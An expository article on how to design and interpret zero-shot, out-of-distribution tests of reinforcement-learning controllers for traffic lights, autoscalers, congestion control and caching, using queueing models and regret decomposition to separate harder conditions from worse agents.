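# Zero-shot out-of-distribution testing of reinforcement-learning agents: what held-out traffic and resource shifts can and cannot establish

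## Agents that manage traffic and capacity, and how they are tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have applied it to traffic lights for about two decades, and also to computer networks and cloud services. In each case, a controller divides limited capacity among users whose arrival times it does not control. Demand changes, and sometimes capacity does too, so an operator considering such an agent wants to know how it will behave in conditions it was not trained on. The usual test is to train the agent under one set of conditions, then run it under another without further training.

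### The autoscaler

An autoscaler is a program that adds or removes copies of a web service as demand rises and falls. Each copy, or replica, handles a share of the incoming requests and costs money while it runs. The autoscaler should run enough replicas that users don't wait, but not so many that the operator pays for idle machines. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of this task modeled on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

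Every 15 seconds their agent receives an *observation* of six numbers: processor utilisation, memory use, request rate, error rate, the current number of replicas, and the 95th-percentile latency, which is the response time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed. It then takes an *action*. It may add one or two replicas, remove one or two, or leave the number alone, within limits of one and ten. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a *reward*, which before rescaling is

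r = −(0.01 × replicas + 1.0 × V)

where V is 1 if the step counts as a service-level violation and 0 if it does not. A service-level violation is a time step in which latency or errors exceed the agreed limit, and Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 500 milliseconds and 5% errors. Three replicas and no violation give a reward of −0.03; the same three replicas with a violation give −1.03. One violation therefore costs as much as keeping a spare replica for 100 steps, or 25 minutes. The designers chose that exchange rate, and it settles how much caution training will favour.

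An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here 240 steps or a simulated hour. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, though many training methods give later rewards less weight. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Zhang and colleagues use a small neural network as the policy, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the return. Mao (2020), in *Network System Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, explains how one common family of methods does this. These methods run the current policy, record the return that followed each action, and adjust the parameters to make actions with better-than-average results more probable.

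An agent's actions affect later states as well as the current one. If the agent removes a replica when traffic is low, that replica is missing when the next surge arrives. The agent can add only two replicas per step, so going from one to five takes at least two steps. *VERA* (2026), a study of memory scaling, gives this dependence of future states on present actions as the reason resource allocation suits reinforcement learning. Threshold rules react only after utilisation has crossed a preset limit, whereas a learned policy could in principle add capacity earlier if its observations contain some sign that demand will rise.

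Training also involves chance. The network starts from random parameters and the agent tries actions partly at random, so two runs of the same algorithm on the same workload end in different policies. The *training seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. Zhang and colleagues trained six algorithms with five seeds each. For one algorithm, TD3, some seeds produced a working autoscaler and others a useless one. A result from a single seed measures only one policy and may be weak evidence of how well the algorithm performs in general.

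Load is the arrival rate divided by the service capacity. In this simulator a replica reaches full processor utilisation at about 136 requests a minute, so two replicas that receive 200 requests a minute run at a load of 0.74. Load rises to 1.47 if demand doubles to 400 requests a minute, or if demand stays the same and one of the two replicas fails. Above 1, requests arrive faster than the service can finish them. An autoscaler partly sets its own load, because it chooses how many replicas to run, but it does not control the stream of requests or the capacity available for it to claim.

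### Vehicles, packets and jobs

The same form fits a road junction. A phase is a set of traffic movements that can proceed together without conflict. According to *VissimRL* (2026), a software framework for training signal controllers, most agents either adjust the length of phases or switch between them. They typically observe the queue lengths and the current phase. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the agent sets the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds. Seconds of green take the place of replicas, but the agent cannot create more of them because giving one street a green means giving another a red.

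In internet congestion control, each sender has to decide how fast to transmit over shared links, usually without knowing their capacity. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained an agent named Aurora for this in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. Aurora changes its sending rate based on recent measurements of whether delay is rising, how delay compares with the lowest delay seen on that connection, and how many packets were sent for each one acknowledged. Its reward grows with throughput and falls with delay and lost packets.

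In job scheduling, the arrivals are pieces of computing work. One of Mao's agents assigns each incoming job to one of ten simulated servers of unequal speed, based on the job's size and the work already waiting at each server. It loses reward for every unfinished job as time passes. "Traffic" may therefore mean vehicles, packets, requests or jobs.

Mao calls the problem of controlling such systems input-driven, because they respond to an outside process, the arrivals, as well as to the agent's decisions. If a run of large jobs arrives just after the agent makes a good choice, the queues grow and the reward drops anyway. This makes it hard to tell a good action from a lucky one during training. It also complicates testing, because a fair comparison of two controllers needs the same arrivals for both, or enough episodes for differences in arrivals to average out.

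### Training away from the live system

Most of these agents learn in simulators or on recorded traces, which are logs of past demand or network conditions that researchers can replay. One reason is that training on a live service is slow. Zhang and colleagues gave each policy 50,000 training steps, which at 15 seconds a step would take almost nine days on a live service for one seed of one algorithm. Mao estimates that a video-streaming agent trained naively on real downloads would need more than ten years. In simulation, the basic congestion-control agent in *Fair-Aurora* (2026) completed 1.6 million steps in about 20 minutes on one machine.

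Live training can also do damage. An untrained policy acts almost at random, and Mao found that early versions of his job scheduler, Decima, built up a backlog they could never clear, which no operator would accept in a service with paying customers. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore expect many real deployments to train offline or in simulation first and then transfer the finished policy.

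Simulators differ from the real world. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how such differences affect traffic-light control by training agents in one simulated environment and running them in a second that stood in for the real road. It kept layout and demand the same and changed one of four things at a time: the sensor readings, the way actions take effect, the behaviour of vehicles or the objective. Performance fell in all four cases, most of all when the lights responded to the agent's requests with a delay. An agent may therefore do badly on the street even under the demand it trained on, so a field failure during a surge is not necessarily due to the surge.

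A good score in training does not settle the matter either. Kirk and colleagues observe that much research in reinforcement learning evaluates a policy on the very environment in which it learned, which in other branches of machine learning would count as testing on the training data. Al Rafi and colleagues find the same habit in most work on traffic signals. Mao's load-balancing experiments give a concrete case of what can go wrong. The training jobs came in two sizes, small and large, and the agent learned to keep one server free for the small ones. Under that mix the habit made sense. When the mix of jobs changed, the agent went on reserving the server, which wasted capacity and slowed the whole system. Nothing in its training score could have given warning, because the training workload never penalised the reservation. (Whether one should call this memorisation is a further matter.)

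### A family of decision problems

Theorists describe a single task of this kind as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

One such process describes one service under one regime of demand. To speak of training in some conditions and testing in others, one needs a family of them, and the contextual Markov decision process supplies it. Kirk and colleagues add to the ordinary definition a set C of contexts and a probability distribution p(c) over that set. The context c may affect the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and what the agent gets to observe, while the available actions remain the same. As Weltevrede, Spaan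 and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, put it, the context is drawn at the start of an episode and fixed thereafter. Each value of c picks out one ordinary decision process, and the score of a policy π over the family is its average return:

J(π) = E_{c ~ p(c)} [ R(π, c) ]

where R(π, c) is the expected return of π in context c. The experimenter then chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Because J is an average, it also depends on how often each context comes up. A policy that handles steady demand well and collapses in surges can still post a respectable J if surges make up a small share of the test.

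For the autoscaler, a context might be an arrival pattern together with a ceiling on the number of replicas. The pattern is fixed within a context, even though demand changes from minute to minute. One of the workloads of Zhang and colleagues runs at 80 requests a minute, jumps to 240 and drops back to 80, and the whole sequence is a single context. For a road junction, *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) randomises the demand pattern from one training episode to the next, which amounts to drawing a new c each time. Kirk and colleagues exclude ordinary random noise within an episode from the context, so two episodes with the same c can still differ in detail.

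The definition does not specify whether the agent can observe the context. The autoscaler observes the current request rate but receives no label for the traffic pattern. Aurora never observes its link's capacity and must rely on the effects of its own sending. Its input covers several recent intervals because a short history can reveal a change that a single reading would miss.

### From training run to comparison

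With these pieces the basic test takes five steps.

1. Train the agent on the training contexts. Zhang and colleagues used a workload whose request rate wanders at random between 30 and 250 a minute.
2. Freeze the policy. In the training loop that *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes, the agent acts through an episode in the SUMO traffic simulator, stores what happened, and updates its networks at the end. Freezing leaves out the update. A frozen policy still reacts to its observations, so it can add replicas when latency climbs.
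3. Change the demand or the capacity.
4. Run full episodes for every training seed and record the results, for the autoscaler the total cost, the number of violations and the average number of replicas.
5. Compare these results with those of another controller in the same contexts.

The other controller is needed for comparison because 20 violations in an hour may have been unavoidable for any controller if the surge was severe enough. Zhang and colleagues use the standard Kubernetes rule, which multiplies the current number of replicas by the ratio of processor utilisation to a 70% target and rounds up. Two replicas at 75% give 2 × 75/70 = 2.14, so the rule sets three. This is a natural choice because many operators would run the rule if they rejected the agent. *ScaleBench* (2026), a platform for testing autoscalers, notes that Kubernetes deployments commonly rely on this kind of rule.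 For road traffic, the usual equivalents are a fixed timetable of green lights and a vehicle-actuated controller, which gives longer green lights to longer queues.

The five steps measure how well the agent performs under the shift, but explaining that performance requires different evidence. Suppose the frozen autoscaler has fewer violations than the Kubernetes rule in a surge. It may have learned to recognise the start of a surge, or it may avoid violations just by keeping more replicas running at all times, which would look wasteful on a quiet day. The second explanation is hard to dismiss for Zhang and colleagues' agents, which averaged 2.7 to 3.8 replicas, compared with 2.0 to 3.0 for the rule.

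Aurora raises the same difficulty. Jay and colleagues trained it on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, then tested it on links of up to 128, where it used nearly all the capacity. This is strong evidence of how well Aurora handles faster links, but it doesn't establish why. Jay and colleagues had deliberately built its observations from ratios and trends, leaving out quantities such as delay in milliseconds that vary between links in ways that don't help the agent. Some of the credit probably belongs to that choice of inputs rather than to anything the agent learned in training. Aurora also did poorly on links with a delay of 1 millisecond. Jay and colleagues attribute this to packet processing in the test equipment, which added noise of about 1 millisecond that was missing from the training simulator.

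An agent's apparent success or failure under a shift can also be due to the comparator. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) re-examined three published controllers under disturbances, and seven of its nine preregistered predictions failed. DeepRM, a learned job scheduler, stayed well ahead of its comparator when information arrived late, but the size of its lead depended on how the test handled outdated actions, because the test procedure left the comparator doing nothing in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. A learned autoscaler lost to its comparator under disturbance, but the comparator had already won in all 30 test windows without any disturbance.

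## What makes a test zero-shot and out of distribution

The third step of the basic test, changing the demand or the capacity, can mean replaying an ordinary Tuesday with new random arrivals or tripling the traffic within seconds. Researchers describe both as zero-shot tests, and often as out-of-distribution tests too, but a test can be one without being the other. It is zero-shot if the controller gets no training on the test conditions. It is out of distribution if the training distribution produced those conditions very rarely or never.

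### Zero-shot policy transfer

Kirk and colleagues define the problem formally under the name *zero-shot policy transfer*. From the set of contexts C, the experimenter chooses a training set C_train and a test set C_test, and rescales the probabilities p(c) within each so that they sum to one. For a context c in the test set this gives

p_test(c) = p(c) / Σ p(c′), summed over all c′ in C_test

and every other context gets probability zero. The agent may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps and episodes. The objective is again the average return J(π), now with contexts drawn from p_test.

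The training process must not use any data from C_test. On a strict reading, this also rules out using C_test to select a policy. If a team trains five seeds, runs all five in a surge and reports the best one, it has used the surge to choose the policy, and the reported score is too favourable. Many surge tests also use only one surge. Kirk and colleagues caution against a test set with a single context, because researchers may end up with a method that suits that context but not similar ones.

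The training and test sets may overlap, however. In Procgen, a suite of generated video games and a running example in the survey, agents train on 200 levels of a game, and the test draws from all levels, including those 200. The overlap hardly matters there because the 200 are a small share of all the levels. It could matter a good deal in a traffic test with six demand patterns if four came from training, since an agent might get a respectable average from those four while doing poorly on the two new ones.

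### New draws, new values and new combinations

Suppose a signal controller trains on a junction with 400 to 1,000 vehicles an hour. The easiest test keeps the same demand generator and changes only its random seed, so the agent faces new arrival sequences from the distribution it trained on. Kirk and colleagues regard such tests as a sensible minimum for the whole field but a weak test of generalisation. Success shows that the agent did not merely memorise particular sequences.

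*Interpolation* means testing on new values inside the trained range. If training used only 400, 700 and 1,000 vehicles an hour, testing at 850 is interpolation. That rate is strictly out of distribution because it never occurred in training, but the agent has trained on both lower and higher rates. Success suggests that the policy changes sensibly between the trained rates.

*Extrapolation* means going outside the range, say to 1,400. The training data don't constrain what the network does there, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard method to respond correctly. They think success would require something extra, such as prior knowledge, helpful structure in the network, or adaptation during the test. So when an agent does succeed, it is worth looking for what helped it. For instance, Aurora's ratios and trends may have stayed within the range seen in training even when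 the link speed did not.

A test value can be inside or outside the training range only if the setting has an order. Junction layouts have no order, so a layout either appeared in training or did not. Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation on ordered settings as the easiest and extrapolation to new values of unordered settings as the hardest. Difficulty also increases with the number of settings outside their training range at once, and decreases if the agent trained on a wider range, even when the test value is still beyond it.

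A test can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. In the survey's example, a simulated physical task, training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that appeared in training only separately. Kirk and colleagues call this *combinatorial interpolation*.

In traffic and computing systems, whether a test counts as interpolation depends on which quantities describe the context, so the label can be misleading. Suppose a service normally runs at a load of 0.4. During training, demand sometimes doubles and capacity sometimes halves, but never at the same time, so the load never exceeds 0.8. A test that applies both changes at once keeps each setting within its training range, and is an interpolation by that measure. But it raises the load to 1.6, which is far outside the training range and more than the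 service can handle, so the queue grows for as long as the condition lasts. Conversely, if an experimenter raises demand and capacity tenfold together, both settings are far outside their training ranges but the load is still 0.4. A report that gives only the raw settings may therefore omit the relevant quantity.

The speed of a surge can also be new, since the whole arrival pattern belongs to the context. An autoscaler may have trained on demand that rose slowly from 80 to 240 requests a minute, passing through every rate in between. If demand makes the same climb in a single 15-second step, no request rate is new, but the agent now faces the high rate with the number of replicas that suited the low one. Zhang and colleagues' surge to 240 requests a minute is an example, since that rate lies within the range of their training workload.

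### Frozen, adapting and learning controllers

A frozen network without memory is the simplest controller to classify. Each action depends only on the current observation, so if it copes with a surge, it must already have had suitable responses to the observations it receives during the surge.

An agent with frozen parameters can still adapt during a test if it has memory. The formal definition allows the policy to use the whole history of the episode, and a recurrent network does so by passing an internal state from one step to the next. Such an agent might detect in the first few minutes that half its servers have gone and behave differently from then on. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot, provided that the adaptation happens within one episode. Success is then evidence that training produced a policy that can identify the conditions and respond to them. It is weaker evidence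 about performance just after the shift, because a good average over the episode can hide a poor start. A plot of performance against time since the shift would reveal one.

Whether a test is zero-shot can depend on where an episode ends. A simulator can clear the agent's memory after each simulated hour, whereas a live service runs continuously. If the tester lets the memory carry over, the agent can use the first surge to prepare for the second, and its later scores are no longer zero-shot. Many training programs also rescale each input by a running average of its past values. If that average keeps updating between test episodes, the controller is still changing even though the network's weights are fixed.

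A test is not zero-shot if the controller keeps learning online, because the controller updates its parameters with data from the test context. Its score then measures the starting policy and the learning algorithm together. An operator who plans to leave learning on may want that measurement, but it does not show that the trained policy suited the new conditions. For one autoscaler, frozen and online evaluation led to opposite conclusions.

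Kirk and colleagues argue that even a controller that will keep learning needs decent zero-shot performance, because it would otherwise be unsafe to switch on. They add that a frozen policy may be preferable in high-stakes uses, because an operator would probably have to repeat any costly verification or audit after every update.

### New contexts and new states

The state, unlike the context, changes from moment to moment. It includes how many replicas are running and how much work is waiting. A new context can consist largely of states the agent saw in training, so "unseen conditions" could mean either a new context or new states.

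In the simulated autoscaler, the request rate may be the only one of the agent's six observations that a surge takes outside its training experience. Suppose demand in training never exceeds 200 requests a minute and the test surge reaches 400. Two replicas in that surge run at a load of 1.47. Early in training, the agent removes replicas more or less at random, and whenever this leaves one replica at 200 requests a minute, the load is also 1.47. The processor saturates and latency climbs, much as they would in the surge, so the agent has already experienced overload before the test.

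*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by the starting states of the test. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading to it in the training contexts. Every starting state is reachable in *reachable generalisation*, and none is in *unreachable generalisation*. The paper's standard example of an unreachable task is a grid world with a background colour absent from training, because no action can change the background.

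This definition requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists, not that the agent has ever taken it. Even an agent that has visited a state may act badly there. Long queues come up mostly early in training, before the agent has learned to avoid causing them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, trains the agent mainly on the current policy's recent experience, so a good agent gets little further practice at clearing a backlog. This would do no harm if the test context were the same as the training context because, as Weltevrede and colleagues note, a policy can earn the maximum return on a single task by acting correctly only in the states an optimal policy visits. But a surge may return the agent to states it has not trained on for a long time.

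Success on a reachable test is also ambiguous. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that a policy completely overfitted to the reachable states would pass such a test perfectly. Even a lookup table with the right action for every reachable state would pass, without encoding anything the states have in common.

Weltevrede and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows what changes when the test states are unreachable during training. The agent moves through a cross-shaped grid towards the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting position and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour exactly predicts the correct move, so a policy can perform perfectly by using the colour and ignoring the agent's position. An agent trained with PPO, mostly on those routes, did not cope with a new background colour. A second agent began each episode with a phase of pure exploration,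 of random length. This spread its training over all the reachable states, where colour no longer predicted the correct move, and it succeeded with colours it had never seen. The comparison covered 100 training seeds.

An autoscaler could learn a similar coincidental correlation. Once the agent is competent, many replicas are nearly always running when demand is high, so its recent experience includes few cases of high demand with few replicas. If several replicas then fail while demand is high, the agent has to separate high demand from a high replica count, which used to occur together.

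Weltevrede and colleagues treat training and test tasks as draws from one distribution, so they count the new colours as unreachable but still in distribution. Being unreachable and being out of distribution are therefore separate properties.

Applying this to surges and resource cuts requires care because Weltevrede and colleagues consider only contexts that change the starting state, while demand and capacity also change what happens next. If the request rate counts as part of the state, 400 requests a minute is unreachable in the example above, since no action by the autoscaler brings in more users. Saturated processors are still reachable. After a resource cut, an action can have a different effect in a reachable state. A service with four running replicas and rising latency looks the same before and after a cut that limits it to four, but after the cut the action "add one replica" does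 nothing. Even a policy that was optimal in every state reachable during training has no performance guarantee in that case.

### Which conditions were new in a caching study

*Learning Selective Merge Policies for Deadline-Constrained Coded Caching via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yousefiramandi, 2026) is unusually explicit about which test conditions the agent had already encountered. The task is *coded caching*, in which a server sends requested packets over a shared link to users who have each stored some packets in advance. If one user wants packet A and holds B, and another wants B and holds A, the server can broadcast both in a single combined packet. Each user then subtracts the packet they already hold to recover the one they want.

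The simulator has five users and ten pending requests, each with a deadline. In every time slot, the agent either merges two requests or sends the most urgent one alone. Merging uses the link efficiently in the current slot, but it leaves a combined entry in the queue that is harder to match with later requests, while the other requests get closer to their deadlines.

Training followed a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly difficult stages. The catalogue grew from 60 files to 80 and then 100. The fraction of packets each user stores fell from 0.50 to 0.40 and then 0.30, which makes useful merges rarer. In the final setting, the longest possible deadline was 20 slots. Yousefiramandi trained four seeds, chose one using separate validation runs, and tested it without retraining under eight conditions, with 10,000 episodes for each. Seven of these conditions differ from the final training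 setting in one quantity. The comparator, SACM++, is a hand-written rule that merges whenever possible. The score is the average number of packets transmitted per slot minus the number that expired.

| Test condition | Relation to training | Agent's score | SACM++ score | Expired entries per episode (agent / SACM++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 files, 0.30 stored, deadlines up to 20 | final stage | 0.976 | 0.726 | 14 / 29 |
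| 60 files | value seen in stage 1 | 0.975 | 0.726 | 14 / 29 |
| 120 files | value never seen | 0.976 | 0.725 | 14 / 29 |
| 150 files | value never seen | 0.975 | 0.725 | 14 / 29 |
| 0.40 stored | value seen in stage 2 | 1.038 | 0.580 | 17 / 40 |
| 0.20 stored | value never seen | 0.919 | 0.828 | 11 / 18 |
| Deadlines up to 10 | maximum never used | −0.002 | −0.451 | 60 / 81 |
| Deadlines up to 30 | maximum never used | 1.204 | 1.141 | 4 / 11 |

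Yousefiramandi calls the 60-file and 0.40 conditions "curriculum-seen" and reserves "out-of-distribution" for the other five. The latter label is meant narrowly, since the number of users, the queue length and the method of filling the caches never change. The results therefore concern new parameter values within one family of simulated systems.

Even the curriculum-seen tests combine familiar values in ways that did not occur in training. In training, the catalogue had 60 files only when users stored half of all packets, and the stored fraction was 0.40 only with 80 files. The tests pair 60 files with a stored fraction of 0.30, and 100 files with 0.40.

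The tests with 120 and 150 files barely change the statistics of the agent's inputs, although they count as extrapolations because the catalogue is larger than any in training. The inputs describe who holds what, how urgent each request is and how large the merged entries have become. Each user stores a fixed fraction of all packets, so the chance that a given user holds a given packet is 0.30 whether the catalogue has 60 files or 150. Two pending requests are a little less likely to be for the same packet in a larger catalogue, but with 100 files the chance is already only one in a thousand. Yousefiramandi accordingly treats catalogue size as a sanity check on the input features. The agent's score moves by 0.001 across the three catalogue tests, and so does that of the hand-written rule. This is no evidence that the agent learned something general about catalogues, because it had almost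 no opportunity to fail.

The stored fraction does change the inputs. At 0.20 there are fewer pairs to merge, and the agent's lead over the SACM++ rule shrinks from 0.250 to 0.091. At 0.40 the lead grows to 0.458. About 70% of that growth came from the rule getting worse, and the rest from the agent getting better. The rule merged at every opportunity and let more deadlines pass. The agent held up in both directions, but the size of its lead depends as much on the rule's performance as on its own.

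The deadline tests are the most instructive, partly because they differ in a way their labels don't show. Each new request draws its deadline at random between 1 and the maximum, which was 20 in training. With a maximum of 10, the agent has seen every deadline many times in training, but the mixture is different. About half of new requests in training had a deadline of 10 or less, so the chance that ten new requests all did was about one in 1,024. Queues of urgent requests were less rare than this, because deadlines count down while requests wait. With a maximum of 30, a third of new requests have deadlines between 21 and 30, which never occurred in that training. The crowded queues of the short-deadline test are therefore reachable in something like Weltevrede and colleagues' sense, but the long deadlines are not, because no action can lengthen a deadline.

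The agent had far more trouble with the short deadlines than with the long ones, the opposite of what we should see if novelty were the main difficulty. Under short deadlines its score fell to about zero, below the 0.019 of a rule that never merges and always sends the most urgent request. No method beat the agent on this score in the other seven conditions. Other measures under short deadlines were mixed. SACM++ completed more requests per slot than the agent (1.60 against 1.24) but missed only slightly more (1.05 against 0.97). The short-deadline task was harder for every method, though. The never-merging rule, for example, had scored 0.845 under the original deadlines.

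The way deadlines are encoded may also have contributed to the results. The network receives each deadline rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the simulator divides by the current maximum, then 10 slots in the short-deadline test produce the same input as 20 did in training, and the agent responds to urgent requests as though they had twice the time. Likewise, a deadline of 30 slots would be encoded as 20 was in training, so the new deadlines would never give the network new input values. A fixed divisor would have different effects and would change the interpretation of both results.

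Yousefiramandi also studied skewed demand, in which a few popular files attract most of the requests, but trained a separate agent for it. That agent merged at 99.7% of its opportunities, compared with 31.8% for the original agent. This is not a zero-shot result, because the original agent was never tested on skewed demand. The second agent also had extra inputs describing popularity, so the difference in behaviour cannot be attributed to demand alone.

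### Questions for classifying a test

The following questions place any proposed test of this kind.

1. Can experience from the test contexts change the controller beyond a single episode, or has anyone used test scores to select it? If so, the result is not zero-shot.
2. Which settings change, and is each new value inside the trained range, outside it, or of a kind that has no order? If only the random seed changes, the test is in distribution.
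3. Did training ever combine these values, and did it ever change them this fast?
4. What does the change do to the load and to the agent's inputs? If it leaves both as they were, the test checks an invariance that the designers built in.
5. Could some sequence of actions in the training contexts have led to the states that arise in the test? If so, did the agent still visit them late in training?
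6. Do the agent's actions still have the same effects in those states?

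## Separating a harder task from a worse agent

Under any controller, queues grow when demand surges and shrink when it drops. An agent's score in a shifted test therefore depends on both how hard the new conditions are and how well the agent handles them. The standard textbook queue shows how large the effect of difficulty alone can be, because it involves no control decisions.

### A queue that no policy can improve

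Jobs arrive at random, on average λ a minute, and a single server completes them at an average rate of μ a minute whenever it has work. The gaps between arrivals and the service times both follow exponential distributions, in which short values are common and long ones rare. Queueing theorists call this the M/M/1 queue. If the load ρ = λ/μ is below 1, then in the long run

mean number of jobs present = ρ / (1 − ρ)

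mean time a job spends in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

where both include the job in service. If the server takes jobs in order of arrival, the share that spend more than t minutes in the system is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The table applies these formulas to a server that normally completes 10 jobs a minute and receives 7.

| Condition | Arrivals per minute | Capacity per minute | Load | Mean jobs present | Mean time (minutes) | Jobs over 2 minutes |
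|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 10 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Surge | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 13.5% |
| Drop | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.17 | under 0.001% |
| Resource cut | 7 | 7.78 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 1.29 | 21.1% |

The surge raises demand by 29% but almost quadruples the number of jobs present, because queue length depends on spare capacity, which falls from 3 jobs a minute to 1.

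The server in this queue is always busy when jobs are waiting, so no policy can do better. Changing the order of service would not change the average number of jobs either, unless the controller could tell short jobs from long ones in advance. Yet a tester who put an agent in nominal charge of the server and scored it on queue length would record a severe failure in the surge and a 71% improvement in the drop.

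The surge and the resource cut produce the same load and the same average number of jobs, but jobs take 29% longer in the cut. The cut's rates, 7 arrivals and 7.78 services a minute, are 7/9 of the surge's 9 and 10. Slowing both rates by the same factor makes jobs take longer without changing the average number of jobs. Which shift is harder therefore depends on how the agent is scored. An agent that loses reward for every unfinished job, like Mao's load balancer, would lose the same reward per minute on average in both shifts. If the penalty were instead for each job that takes over 2 minutes, the cut would be harder, because 21.1% of jobs would exceed that limit, compared with 13.5% in the surge.

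A surge also makes measurement noisier. The standard deviation of the number of jobs present is √ρ / (1 − ρ), which rises from 2.8 at normal demand to 9.5 in the surge. A difference between two controllers that is clear at normal demand may take many more test episodes to detect in the surge.

Difficulty also rises steeply with demand in road networks, which are much more complicated than a single queue. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2026) doubled the demand on a simulated network of 28 junctions in *SelectLight*, and queues roughly tripled even for agents that had trained at the doubled level.

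### When demand exceeds capacity

The formulas above fail once the load reaches 1, because the queue no longer settles to an average. For a temporary overload, a *fluid approximation* is more useful. It treats jobs as a steady flow and ignores random variation.

Suppose demand on the same server jumps from 7 to 12 jobs a minute for 30 minutes and then returns to 7. The server completes 10 jobs a minute, so the queue grows by 2 a minute during the surge and reaches 60. Afterwards the server has 3 jobs a minute of spare capacity and needs another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. A job that arrives at the peak waits about 6 minutes.

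The total waiting time is the area of a triangle 50 minutes wide and 60 jobs high, or 1,500 job-minutes. Of these, 600 come after the surge ends. If the test episode stops when demand returns to normal, it leaves out 40% of the delay the surge causes, along with any difference in how well two controllers recover.

Two tests with identical surges can still differ greatly in difficulty, depending on conditions afterward. If normal demand were 9 jobs a minute instead of 7, the same half-hour at 12 would still build a backlog of 60, but the server would need an hour to clear it and the total would be 2,700 job-minutes.

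If demand stays at 12 permanently, the backlog reaches 120 jobs after an hour and 240 after two, and keeps growing. Only a policy that can turn jobs away or add capacity can keep it bounded. The score then depends largely on how long the test runs. Total waiting is 3,600 job-minutes in the first hour and 14,400 over two hours, so doubling the length of the test quadruples the total waiting. An autoscaler can prevent this only until it reaches its maximum capacity. Once all ten replicas are running at a load above 1, its backlog keeps growing as the single server's does.

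### Splitting the change in a score

To separate the two influences, let C(π, c) be the expected cost of policy π in context c, and let C\*(c) be the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve there. *Regret* is the difference between them:

G(π, c) = C(π, c) − C\*(c)

Regret cannot be negative, because no policy beats the best one. Rearranging gives C = C\* + G. Writing this once for the training context c₀ and once for the test context c₁, and subtracting, gives

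C(π, c₁) − C(π, c₀) = [C\*(c₁) − C\*(c₀)] + [G(π, c₁) − G(π, c₀)]

The change in the agent's cost equals the change in the best achievable cost plus the change in the agent's regret. The change in the best achievable cost is the same for every agent. If the score is a return, where higher is better, regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's return, so the change in the agent's return equals the change in the best achievable return minus the change in regret.

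Suppose an agent costs 12 units an hour in training conditions, where the best policy costs 10, so its regret (the difference) is 2. In a traffic surge, the agent costs 26 and the best policy 24. Regret stays at 2, even though the agent's cost looks worse, because both costs rise by 14. In a traffic drop, the agent costs 6 and the best policy 2. Regret doubles to 4, even though the agent's cost looks better, because it falls by only 6 while the best cost falls by 8. An autoscaler that keeps as many spare replicas in quiet hours as in busy ones could produce this pattern, because its cost would fall by less than it should when traffic drops.

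Dividing by the best cost gives yet another ranking. The agent's cost is 1.20 times the minimum in training, 1.08 times in the surge and 3 times in the drop, so by this measure it did better in the surge than in training. The difference suits an operator who pays for each unit of waste, while the ratio helps compare contexts whose costs differ greatly in size. But the ratio becomes erratic when the best cost is close to zero, because even a trivial mistake then makes it very large.

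*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) uses a similar subtraction when training Decima, Mao's job scheduler, to separate good actions from lucky arrivals. Training repeats the same arrival sequence in several episodes and compares each return only with the average for that sequence. This shows which actions were better than the policy's own average, while regret measures the distance to the best possible return.

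The decomposition is true by definition, so the practical difficulty is finding C\*, which can be computed for small problems. In *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control*, Walton and Nicolosi (2026) studied an M/M/1 queue in which the agent picks one of five service speeds at the start of each job, and the cost counts both waiting jobs and energy use. They found the best policy by dynamic programming, which works out the long-run consequences of each speed at each queue length. The policy switches to faster speeds as the queue passes certain thresholds. The three learning algorithms they tested all levelled off close to this optimum. They kept the arrival rate fixed, so their results don't concern a shift, but repeating the calculation at a higher rate would give the best cost in a surge.

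Walton and Nicolosi's experiment also shows why regret needs the same units as the score. They track learning over time with a "pseudo-regret", the excess queue length compared with the optimal policy. But the optimal policy minimises waiting and energy costs together, not queue length alone. An agent that always ran at top speed would have a queue no longer than the optimal policy's, so its pseudo-regret would be zero or negative however much energy it wasted.

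### The same flaw at a different price

Regret excludes the part of the cost that no policy could avoid, but a rise in regret doesn't necessarily mean the agent's decisions got worse.

Suppose an agent in the single-server example wastes 5% of the server's capacity by switching between tasks needlessly, in every context, familiar or not. The server then completes 9.5 jobs a minute instead of 10. In normal conditions, with 7 arrivals a minute, the mean number of jobs rises from 2.33 to 2.80, so the agent's regret is 0.47 jobs. In the surge, with 9 arrivals, the mean rises from 9 to 18, a regret of 9. In the drop, with 4 arrivals, it rises from 0.67 to 0.73, a regret of 0.06.

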